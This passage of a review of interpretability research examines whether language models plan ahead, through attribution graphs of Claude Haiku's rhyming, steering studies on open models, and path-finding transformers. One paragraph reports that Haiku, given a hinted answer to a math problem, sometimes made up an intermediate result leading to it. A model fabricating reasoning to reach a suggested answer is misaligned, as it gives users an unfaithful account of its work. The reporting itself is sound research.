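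Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The team trained an auxiliary network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of these blocks with features that ideally stand for one concept each. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features a_ℓ and the approximate MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

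a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k,

where E and D are learned matrices and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training brings ŷ_ℓ close to the real output and penalises active features. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at any one token.

For each prompt they studied, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features affected one another and the output. Feature s contributes

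A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

to feature t, where w is the strength of the connection between them. The contributions add up, and t becomes active if the total passes its threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rhyme feature has an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 to both "rabbit" and "habit". It adds 2 to each. If a feature for carrots has an activation of 3 and a connection weight of 0.4 to "rabbit", it adds another 1.2 to "rabbit". The totals are then 3.2 for "rabbit" and 2 for "habit", so both may be active together.

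Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers kept those with the most influence on the output and grouped similar features by hand.

The graphs leave several things unexplained:

- **Errors.** The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%. The researchers add the missing part back as "error nodes", so that the graph accounts for the model's real output, but they can't interpret these nodes.
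- **Attention.** The graph takes the attention patterns from the original run as given. It shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position.
- **Suppressed features.** By default, the graph shows only active features. If other features had suppressed a third rhyme, it would be missing from the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Haiku itself.

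### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Haiku was asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", choosing the most probable token at every step.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected it to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line, where one path through the network would favour words that made sense and another words that rhymed.

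The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token, which marks the break between the two lines. Features active at the word "it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et", and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. Just before the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activated others that made the model write the word. The full graph also contained features for parts of words, such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" and "habit" share with "grab".

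This path would satisfy the first condition. For the second, Lindsey and colleagues drew another graph for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features at the newline promoted a group of features that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a". The planned seventh word of the line, "rabbit", therefore seems to have influenced the choice of the fourth, "like".

### Replacing the planned word

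The team tested this account by steering Haiku. In one experiment, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature they had found in another poem. They tried this change at one token at a time, and it affected the final word only at the newline, where the features for the planned words are normally active.

This suggests that the model stores the rhyme at the newline, but the newline may simply be sensitive to any edit. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that edits to open models worked at a single position, which was also the position most sensitive to any added vector. The concept the vector represented changed only the size of the effect.

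In another experiment, the team suppressed only the "rabbit" features and let Haiku write the line again. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, give the result as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The two versions diverge at the fourth word, where the original begins its comparison, so the intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. This is the study's clearest evidence for backward planning.

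The researchers then injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" on a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The table shows the second lines of the four successful examples they published.

| Last word of the first line | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected |
|---|---|---|
| light | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
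| fall | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| delight | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
| Claude | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

None of these lines rhymes, so the injected word overrode the poem's rhyme scheme. One of the "rabbit" lines ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

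The lines also vary in how much they prepare for their endings. The meadow line builds a scene around "green". But three of the four "green" lines attach the word with "and", and three of the four "rabbit" lines use a comparison with "like". Almost any adjective can easily follow "and", and almost any animal can easily follow "like". The model adapted its lines to the new endings, but in some cases it may have needed only a stock phrase.

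The 70% figure measures how often Haiku writes towards a word researchers supplied, not how often it picks a rhyme in advance. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked features for the right words, or the model may not have planned.

### What the second candidate shows

Separate features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before Haiku began the line, so it represented more than one option before making a choice. The probe for story animals could not establish this. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model seems to hold alternative plans in parallel.

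It is less clear that the network fully represented the alternative line ending in "habit", because the team found only the line's last word represented at the newline. They report no evidence that the activations also encoded "a powerful", or any other words that could lead to "habit". In the Sokoban level with two equal routes, the squares of both routes were visible in the agent's memory. In the couplet, the network represented two possible rhymes, but there is evidence of steps leading to only one of them.

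The rewritten line does not fill this gap. It shows that Haiku can write a line that leads to "habit" once researchers suppress "rabbit", but the model may have worked out that line only after the intervention. The "habit" features at the newline may even have played no part, and the model may have found a new rhyme as it wrote. To rule this out, researchers could suppress both candidates and check whether "habit" becomes much rarer than when they suppress "rabbit" alone.

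The study also doesn't show that Haiku assessed the two candidates before one won. "Rabbit" may have won just because it received more support. Both words rhyme with "grab it", but only "rabbit" has an obvious connection with carrots. In the invented example above, that connection raises "rabbit" to 3.2 and leaves "habit" at 2, and the calculation doesn't consider the line that either word would lead to. The researchers had expected meaning and rhyme to combine in this way at the end of the line. The same process could happen at the newline, in which case the model would choose its rhyme early without comparing the lines that the two words would lead to.

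A test of whether the difficulty of writing a line affects the choice of rhyme should make it harder to end the line with "rabbit" without changing the word's connection to the topic. For example, the prompt could forbid comparisons in the second line. If the "rabbit" features at the newline then became weaker and the "habit" features stronger, the difficulty would have affected the choice. Making the first line about a bad habit would not test this, because the new topic would strengthen "habit" by association.

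One late feature in the graph becomes active just before "rabbit" and lowers that word's score, although it raises the scores of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues often see such features before other words too, so this one may not be a sign of assessment. They suspect that the features regulate the model's confidence in its output, but are unsure of their exact role.

It is also unclear when the choice became final. Both lines begin "His hunger was", so both endings could have remained possible for those three words. The "rabbit" features may already have been dominant at the newline, or the choice may have become final only when the model wrote "like".

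### A few poems from one closed model

Maar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a single model. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments, because Haiku's weights are not public and cross-layer transcoders are expensive to train. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the limits of their tools bias which examples they can present.

The researchers describe their case studies as existence proofs. One well-tested couplet can show that a model can plan a rhyme, but not that it usually does. The researchers also tested the injections on a random sample of poems.

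The team also found backward reasoning when a prompt gave Haiku a hard math problem and a hint about the answer. The model sometimes started from the suggested answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. This supports the claim that the model can work backwards from a goal. However, the goal came from the prompt, so the example provides little evidence about how the model chooses between goals of its own.

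Later work on open models has had mixed results. Maar and colleagues could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in 23 models, but *Planning or Improvisation?* did not find a plan at the newline. Maar and colleagues also mostly steered towards a family of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", rather than towards one word over another, so even their positive results do not repeat the finding about two candidates.

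### Dependence on the replacement model

A replacement model can reproduce a network's outputs through a different computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that a transcoder could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations in a small artificial network whose workings were known. The penalty on active features can encourage this. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that different kinds of transcoder sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models.

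In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, transcoders trained separately on each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers in a prompt about capitals and countries. A cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features into the first layer, and the graph no longer showed this mutual strengthening.

In the couplet, "rabbit" and "habit" could have competed over several layers in a similar way. A graph from a cross-layer transcoder might show both candidates but not the competition between them, so the lack of a visible comparison is weak evidence that the model didn't make one.

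The steering experiments are the best reply to the objection because they ran on Haiku itself. Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green" changed the text Haiku wrote, and an error in the graph cannot explain that. Lindsey and colleagues also regard changes in the output as their most important evidence. Some effects on other features follow automatically from how they apply an intervention, so those effects are weaker evidence.

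The interventions are direct evidence that certain activations at the newline influence the rhyme and the words before it. They are weaker evidence that "habit" was active there before the intervention, because that claim still depends on the transcoder and on how the researchers interpreted its features.

### Plans or associations

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the candidates are plans. People who hear "grab it" may think of "rabbit" and "habit" without intending to write about either. The features at the newline might likewise be associations with the first line, one of which happens to suit the end of the next line.

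The effect on "like" counts against the simplest version of this view. If the features were mere associations, suppressing "rabbit" should have changed at most the last word, but it also changed the middle of the line. The experiments with "green" also count against it, because the model wrote lines that led to "green" even though that word had no connection with the rhyme.

An association could also affect the middle of the line. "Like a rabbit" is a familiar pattern, so an active "rabbit" feature might make "like" more probable without any process that works backward from the goal. As with the chess network, there may be no sharp distinction between a learned pattern and a simple plan. Hanna and Ameisen's definition does not depend on that distinction, because it requires only that the representation cause the model to write words that prepare for the ending.

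How well Haiku's line meets that requirement is debatable, because the words before the rhyme prepare for an animal in general more than for a rabbit. The phrase "like a starving" suits many animals, as "small, curious" did in the story about the fox, and a wolf would be a more obvious choice than a rabbit. However, the Haiku study provides causal evidence that the fox example lacked, since removing "rabbit" removed the comparison.

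Maar and colleagues devised a way to measure this kind of preparation. They remove the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then ask the model to complete the second line. If the model produces the original rhyme more often for these lines than for lines written for other rhymes, the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely. Among Haiku's altered lines, the one about the meadow would probably do better on this test than "who tried to be helpful and green".

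## Which language models plan ahead, and on which tasks

The evidence from "rabbit" and "habit" comes from one closed model. Four other studies have looked for planning in open language models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. All four conclude that some of these models prepare for a word before writing it, but their findings on the smallest models differ, largely because they define planning differently.

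### One word ahead

The simplest test of planning uses grammar. A model has to choose between "a" and "an", or between "is" and "are", before it writes the word that determines which is correct.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this with Qwen-3, a family of open models. They used 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", of which 105 called for "an". Every model wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. But the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters also wrote "a" in every case that called for "an". Accuracy on the "an" cases rose with model size and passed 80% only at 14 billion parameters.

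The researchers also gave the models 360 subtraction problems, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The smallest models failed when the answer called for "is", the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and models with 8 billion or more parameters were always right. When the researchers supplied the verb, the small models nearly always gave the right number, even if the result was "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb.

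The researchers traced circuits of features, much as the Haiku study had done, to find out how the larger models take this step. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting strengthened other features that promote "an". Setting the features for the coming word to zero made the models less likely to write a correct "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the failures. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models write by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

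An "accountant" feature might also raise the score of "an" directly. The researchers checked this by freezing all the other features, so that their edit could affect the output only directly. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through the intermediate features.

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters have what the researchers call nascent circuits. When these models correctly chose "an", many features for the coming word were active. Far fewer were active when they failed. The two smallest models had few of these features active in either case, and the largest had many active in both. The mid-sized models therefore seem to have the mechanism but don't always activate it.

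Maar and colleagues found that smaller models also prepare for a noun before producing it. They tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale". For each pair of nouns, they took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of questions and added it at a single token near the end of a question. In every model, steering towards "elephant" made "an" more common, and steering towards "whale" made "a" more common. The target noun still appeared less often than in ordinary answers to questions about it, so this difference captured only part of what determines the answer.

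A small experiment on Gemma 3 27B suggests that the steering changed the noun directly, not just by changing the article before it. Asked how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, the model normally continues "Now there" with "are 3". After steering at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt themselves, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have affected the number as well as the verb. However, this question was unusually easy to steer. Across the test questions, the number changed in no more than 9% of cases.

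The ability doesn't extend evenly to other languages. In Spanish, where the article has to match the gender of the noun, no Qwen-3 model wrote the feminine "la" correctly more than about 60% of the time, and few features for the coming noun were active. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun after it, roughly as English speakers say a "loaf" of bread. Hanna and Ameisen swapped the features for the coming nouns between ten Chinese sentences. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases for the weakest model and 52% for the best. They conclude that models learn to plan in some cases before others, starting with those that are common in their training text.

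### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted a test that would work at any distance and on any task. They searched Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, for features that meet two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** when the researchers pass the feature through the model's output layer, a token that the model will write later ranks among the top candidates.
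- **Precursor influence:** when they subtract the feature at an earlier position and let the model write again, the next token changes, at least one token on the way changes, and the later token disappears.

A feature that meets both conditions counts as planning. A feature that promotes the later token but matters only immediately before the model writes that token counts as improvisation. The researchers did not classify a case as either if the later token was already in the prompt, or if subtracting the feature turned the output into gibberish.

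They applied the test to 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. (A base model has only learned to continue text, and instruction tuning trains it to follow requests.) The model planned on 13 problems and improvised on 11, and the other 36 were unclassified. It could also switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next within a single solution.

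In one problem, the model had to write a Python program that sorts a list of school subjects by their marks. Each entry is a pair with the subject first and the mark second, so the correct program tells the sorting function to use the second item, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction. When the researchers subtracted this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

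Another example shows that the two criteria can be too loose. The model had to write a function that computes the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and a feature promoting "2" seemed to prepare for the factor n + 2. Nainani and colleagues trace this plan back to the word "find" in the opening instruction, "Write a function to find". But a language model processes text from left to right, so at that word it had no information yet about which number the function should compute. Subtracting the feature there changed the program, but the feature can't have encoded a plan for this formula at that point. Features at later positions may have encoded one, and the two criteria don't distinguish between these cases.

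### What instruction tuning adds

The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 problems on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. If the two groups were equally hard for the base model, all six failures would fall among the planning problems only about 1% of the time. However, problems that need a plan are probably harder.

The base model also planned on some of the problems it failed. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines an ability the base model already has. In the tetrahedral problem, they found features in the base model for both "2" and "-", which they describe as competing plans. The model wrote the wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1), but wrote the correct one when they suppressed "-".

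Here the model seems to have represented a better option than the one it chose. But the wrong formula contains a "2" as well as a minus sign, so both features may have belonged to the same wrong plan. The model may also have worked out the correct formula only after the researchers removed the minus sign, just as Haiku may have worked out its "habit" line only after "rabbit" was suppressed.

Evidence from other models is mixed on whether tuning improves planning. Maar and colleagues found that tuned models generally rhymed better than their base versions and scored higher on measures of planning. In the Qwen-3 family, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an", but the tuned models were much better at choosing "is" in the subtraction task. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, because the subtraction task resembles the mathematics that instruction tuning emphasises.

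### Rhymes in open models

Writing a rhyme requires a model to look further ahead than choosing an article does. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot that Haiku had rhymed with "rabbit". The model completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria before the last word. Some features responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab", and together they produced "habit" at the end. The Haiku team had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku. However, this is only one couplet, and "grab it" is an awkward phrase to rhyme with.

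Maar and colleagues used far more material: ten families of rhymes, with 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they computed

s = 1.5 · (average activation for "-ight" lines − average activation for "-ing" lines)

and added s at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For example, after a line that ends in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

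Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. To test whether the rest of the line prepared for the rhyme, the researchers used the earlier measure, in which the model completes the second line without seeing the first. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. After steering, the new rhyme reappeared at a similar rate, so steering had also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers conclude that models with at least 1 billion parameters plan, though the smaller ones do so more weakly.

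Shared subject matter could explain some of this result. A first line that ends in "night" is often about the night, and a second line about the stars may end in "light" or "bright" without any plan to rhyme. The steering vectors may also encode some of this subject matter, because they are averages over lines that end in such words.

The circuits in Qwen-3 suggest that the model retrieves the rhyme only near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and traced circuits for up to 100 successful couplets per model. A larger model starts the second line without much preparation for the rhyme. Features that mark the approaching end of the line then become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. This attention copies forward features for the rhyming sound, and the model picks a word that fits. When the researchers strengthened the end-of-line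 features early in the second line, most models rhymed more than two words too soon. Weakening these features mostly eliminated the rhyme but left the text fluent.

The researchers then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without the replacement, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed roughly 60% of the time. The replacement also changed words earlier in the second line, which might suggest preparation, but these changes did not make the new rhyme easier to produce. When the researchers removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it produced that rhyme about as often after the original line as after the altered one.

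In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model seemed to prepare a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features in ordinary stories, the model sometimes wrote a phrase that led to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in this model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, were coherent and had adapted the words before it.

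### Whether the rhyme moves to the line break

In Haiku, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Llama 3.1 70B, also store the rhyme at that point, and whether they use it.

Probes were first trained to predict the rhyming word from the activations at different positions. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

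The next experiment patched activations between pairs of prompts. One prompt said "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the other ended in "fear" instead. If the model gets the rhyme from the activations at the line break, replacing them with those from the "fear" prompt should make the second line rhyme with "fear". The table shows how often this worked when the activations were replaced at every layer.

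| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break. No other model exceeded 7% there. A probe could read the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but these models still took it from the last word of the first line.

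Patching one layer at a time showed that information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. In the early layers of Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30, this effect dropped sharply and the effect of patching the line break rose, peaking at 63% in layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's activations replaced, recorded these heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, while using random sets of heads had no effect. All these figures come from five pairs of prompts, so they are imprecise, but a steering experiment with more data showed the same pattern.

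The results match those of Maar and colleagues, who found that steering at the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads that read from both the last word and the line break. Copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run into a normal run recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect on four couplets. Gemma 3 27B could still prepare for the rhyme and produce it when they blocked attention to either position, but not when they blocked both. So this model can get the rhyme from the line break as well as from the last word.

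A model that represents a rhyme at the line break isn't necessarily planning a particular word, since the heads may only be copying the sound of the first line's ending. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, and their prompts already included the first few words of the second line, so they did not test whether the model prepares for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested this and found that steering the two Gemma models at the line break gave results comparable to steering them at the last word.

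They also tried to steer the models at the line break towards one of two rhyming words, "light" or "night". On the prompt they report, this changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. These models may therefore choose the rhyming sound early but leave the exact word largely undecided. That would differ from Haiku, where the two candidate words had separate features. Neither of these studies found two specific words represented at the line break, with one chosen over the other.

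### Why the results for small models differ

The four studies required different evidence, and the table shows how far this shaped their conclusions.

| Study | Smallest model | What counts as evidence | Result for small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | 2 billion | A feature for one later token also changes the tokens before it | Improvises on the couplet, plans in some code |
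| Maar and colleagues | 1 billion | Steering changes the ending, and the earlier words make that ending more likely | Weak planning |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 0.6 billion | Features for the coming word or rhyme cause suitable words before it | Almost none below 4 billion |
| Ma and Rui | 0.6 billion | Patching the line break changes the rhyme | No use of the line break |

The evidence from steering depends on where the researchers intervene. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line, especially in the early layers, is close to changing the word itself. The next line will then end in a different rhyme whether the model planned it from the start or looked back for it at the last moment, so successful steering at this position is compatible with the late look-up in the Qwen-3 circuits. Patching the line break is a stricter test of whether the model stores the rhyme early, but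 a model that fails it could still prepare for the rhyme by looking back at the first line's last word throughout the next line.

The studies also differ in what they count as a goal. Nainani and colleagues require a feature for the exact token the model later writes, while Maar and colleagues count any word in the rhyme family as a success. Qwen-3 represents a rhyme partly through separate features for its vowel and final consonant. A model that aims for a sound in this way would fail Nainani and colleagues' test until it chose a word.

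The sharpest disagreement is over whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it. Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both tested Qwen models and reached different answers. Maar and colleagues removed the opening line before asking for the last word, so only the words of the second line could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen steered the model towards the rhyme while it completed the line. This strong cue may have hidden a small contribution from the words in between, so weak preparation could appear in the first test and not in the second.

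The prompts also matter in the article task. Maar and colleagues showed the models two sample answers, one with "a" and one with "an", and kept only questions that at least two of three small models had answered correctly. Hanna and Ameisen gave one random example, which usually contained "a". They also tested whether the model chose the right article without intervention, whereas Maar and colleagues measured whether an intervention shifted the balance between "a" and "an". An intervention can shift that balance even in a model that gets most cases of "an" wrong.

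The evidence is consistent with small models tending weakly to prepare for a word or a sound, with this tendency seldom controlling a whole line. It does not support the idea that planning begins at a single model size. Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, but Llama 3.1 70B does not, so training or design must matter as well as size.

### Larger and newer models

These studies provide little direct evidence about frontier models, the most capable current systems. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters, and the circuit analysis only covers models up to 14 billion, partly because few open transcoders exist for larger ones. The Haiku evidence comes from a commercial model released in 2024. Planning improved with size in the Qwen-3 family, but we can't tell from a trend across small models how far ahead a much larger one plans.

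Training may also affect how much a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs puts more pressure on it to plan, because it has to continue from its own mistakes. They did not compare training methods to test this.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a tool that could help to find planned words in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool, called the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens. For each layer ℓ, it estimates how a small change in the activations h at one position t would affect the final layer at that position and every later position t′:

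J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a set of activations by J_ℓ and passing the result through the output layer gives a ranked list of words those activations tend to make the model write, immediately or later.

This list can include words the model does not plan to write. When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" ranked highly, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. They seem to track the model's progress through the task. The average also combines the next position with all later ones, so a high rank does not indicate when the model might write the word.

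Researchers would still need to intervene on the model to identify a planned word. The same paper describes a suitable edit, which swaps the strengths of two words in the activations and changes nothing else. In a couplet, researchers could swap the strengths of two candidate rhymes at the line break. If the model then ended the next line with the other rhyme and also changed the words leading up to it, that would be evidence that the model plans towards a particular word. It would not show whether the model had compared the two possible lines.

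## Unchosen branches in path-finding networks and language models

Researchers know every branch of a path-finding puzzle, including the ones the network should not take, so they can check whether the network computed them. By contrast, nobody can list every line that a language model might have written to rhyme with "grab it". Three teams have trained transformers on path-finding puzzles, and another study gave similar puzzles to a large language model.

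### Climbing a tree from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a small transformer that finds paths through trees. The transformer has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt lists the edges of a tree with 16 numbered nodes, then gives the goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node with nothing below it. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass.

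After training on 150,000 trees, the network solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The team's formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size, so the network can't have memorised the answers.

The network chooses each step by working backwards from the goal. In the first layer, the attention head copies the start node of each edge to the position of the end node. For an edge from A to C, the position of C then holds both nodes. A probe could read the whole edge there with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before that layer. The same head copies the goal to the last position of the prompt. In each later layer, the head finds the edge that ends at the node reached so far and copies that edge's start node to the last position. Each layer after the first goes back one edge, so six layers can trace five edges.

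The team tested this with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the same node was the same number of edges above the goal. If the head supplies only that node, the swap should not hurt performance. On paths of up to five edges, the network performed nearly as well as before.

For longer paths, the network also uses positions such as commas, which the team calls register tokens. These hold no information the task needs, so they can serve as working memory. Each register token starts at some other node and climbs, in the same layers as the chain from the goal. The last layers then join chains that overlap. For instance, if the chain from the goal has climbed to node 7 and a register token holds a path from node 2 down to node 7, joining them extends the chain from the goal up to node 2.

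A probe could read these stored sub-paths after the fourth layer with an F1 score of 93%. When the team replaced the register tokens' activations with those from another tree, the predictions did not change on paths of up to four edges, barely changed on paths of five, and changed substantially on longer paths.

### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose the root R has two branches, R → A → C → G and R → B → D → E. The goal is G, and one register token happens to start from D. The table shows the node that each position adds at each layer.

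| Layer | Last position | Register token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G (the goal) | D |
| 2 | C | B |
| 3 | A | R |
| 4 | R | Nothing further |

By the fourth layer, the last position holds the path from G back to R. The node just below R on that path is A, so the network outputs A. The register token holds R → B → D, which is most of the branch the network does not take. Neither chain contains E, because the register tokens don't start from leaves and the chain from the goal includes only nodes above G.

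The network therefore computed part of a branch it did not choose, but that computation did not affect its choice. The path to G has only three edges, and replacing the register tokens' activations made no difference on paths that short.

The register token also could not have assessed the branch as a route to G, because the token comes before the goal in the prompt and each position in this network can draw only on earlier ones. Brinkmann and colleagues found that a register token's starting node depends mainly on its position in the prompt. The token at position 36, for example, usually started from node 6. In the small tree, the register token would hold R → B → D whether the goal was G or E.

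### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a method that can search more of a graph in each layer. The network is given a graph in which several edges may lead to the same node, and it has to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. Every position can attend to every other position, so the order of the prompt matters less.

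In the proposed method, each node stores the set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges a node's set with the set of a node already in that set. In the small tree, this gives the following sets.

| Node | From the list of edges | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | A, B | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, E, G |
| A | C | C, G | C, G |
| B | D | D, E | D, E |

Each merge can double the distance covered, whereas backward chaining adds one edge per layer. Merging would also compute the whole unchosen branch. The set at B includes D and E, although neither is on the way to G.

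To test the account, the team analysed 2,000 puzzles. They weakened or strengthened individual attention links, kept the ones that mattered, and reconstructed what information each carried. Networks that had learned the task made the predicted merges along the path from start to goal in almost every puzzle, but an untrained network did not.

This is good evidence about the path the network takes, but weaker evidence about the other branches. The analysis discards any link it cannot connect to the network's answer, so it would miss merges at B that had no influence on the choice of A. The team proposes that the network merges sets at all nodes simultaneously, which is plausible because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

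The method was also hard to learn. Saparov and colleagues measured a puzzle's difficulty by how many steps a network must search to choose the right branch from the start. The network can either follow a branch to the goal or rule out the others by reaching their ends, so the difficulty is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest other branch, whichever is shorter. Most randomly generated graphs needed a search of only one or two steps, and a network trained on them failed on graphs that needed longer searches. A network trained on an even mix of difficulties was nearly perfect.

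Even with that mix, the share of networks that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. The team trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks were no more likely to learn the task with a given amount of training. Having the network write out its search step by step reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still struggled with larger graphs.

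The team concludes that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search. However, their networks were very small, and they accept that much larger models or different training might succeed. The experiments show that search is hard for transformers to learn from examples, but not how far a current large model can search.

### Covering a branch and assessing it

A network covers a branch if it works out where the branch leads, and assesses the branch if it also uses that result to decide whether to take it. A network could cover B without assessing it if it chose A simply because the set at A contains G, and never used the set at B.

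Researchers could test this by adding G to the set at B and changing nothing else. If the network then gave B a higher probability, it would be using the set to judge that branch. Neither team reports such an experiment. Even a positive result would not show that the network compares the branches, because it might reject B when its set lacks G, whatever the set at A contained. The Sokoban agent's blocked routes raise the same difficulty.

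The tree network also has a cruder mechanism that is closer to comparing branches. When the goal is too far away, the last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children, except leaves. A leaf is a dead end unless it is the goal.

Brinkmann and colleagues traced this to a pattern in the weights. The attention heads ignore edges that start at the current node. Every other edge raises the score of the node where it starts and lowers the score of the node where it ends. If each change is worth one point, then at R in the small tree, A gains a point from A → C and B gains one from B → D, so they tie. C and D each gain one point and lose one, while G and E each lose one. If the branch ended at B, B would gain nothing and A would lead by a point.

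The network chooses between the two children based on what lies beyond each, which arguably makes B a rejected alternative in a minimal sense. But it checks only whether each child has a further edge, and the team describes the mechanism as a heuristic for informed guesses. The heuristic works well on long paths because they leave few of the tree's 16 nodes for side branches, so the wrong child is often a leaf.

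### Unchosen correct paths and decoys

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network holds information about a correct answer it does not give, which they call branch awareness. They trained transformers with the GPT-3 Small architecture on graphs with two correct paths from start to goal, so whenever the network took one, the other was left unchosen.

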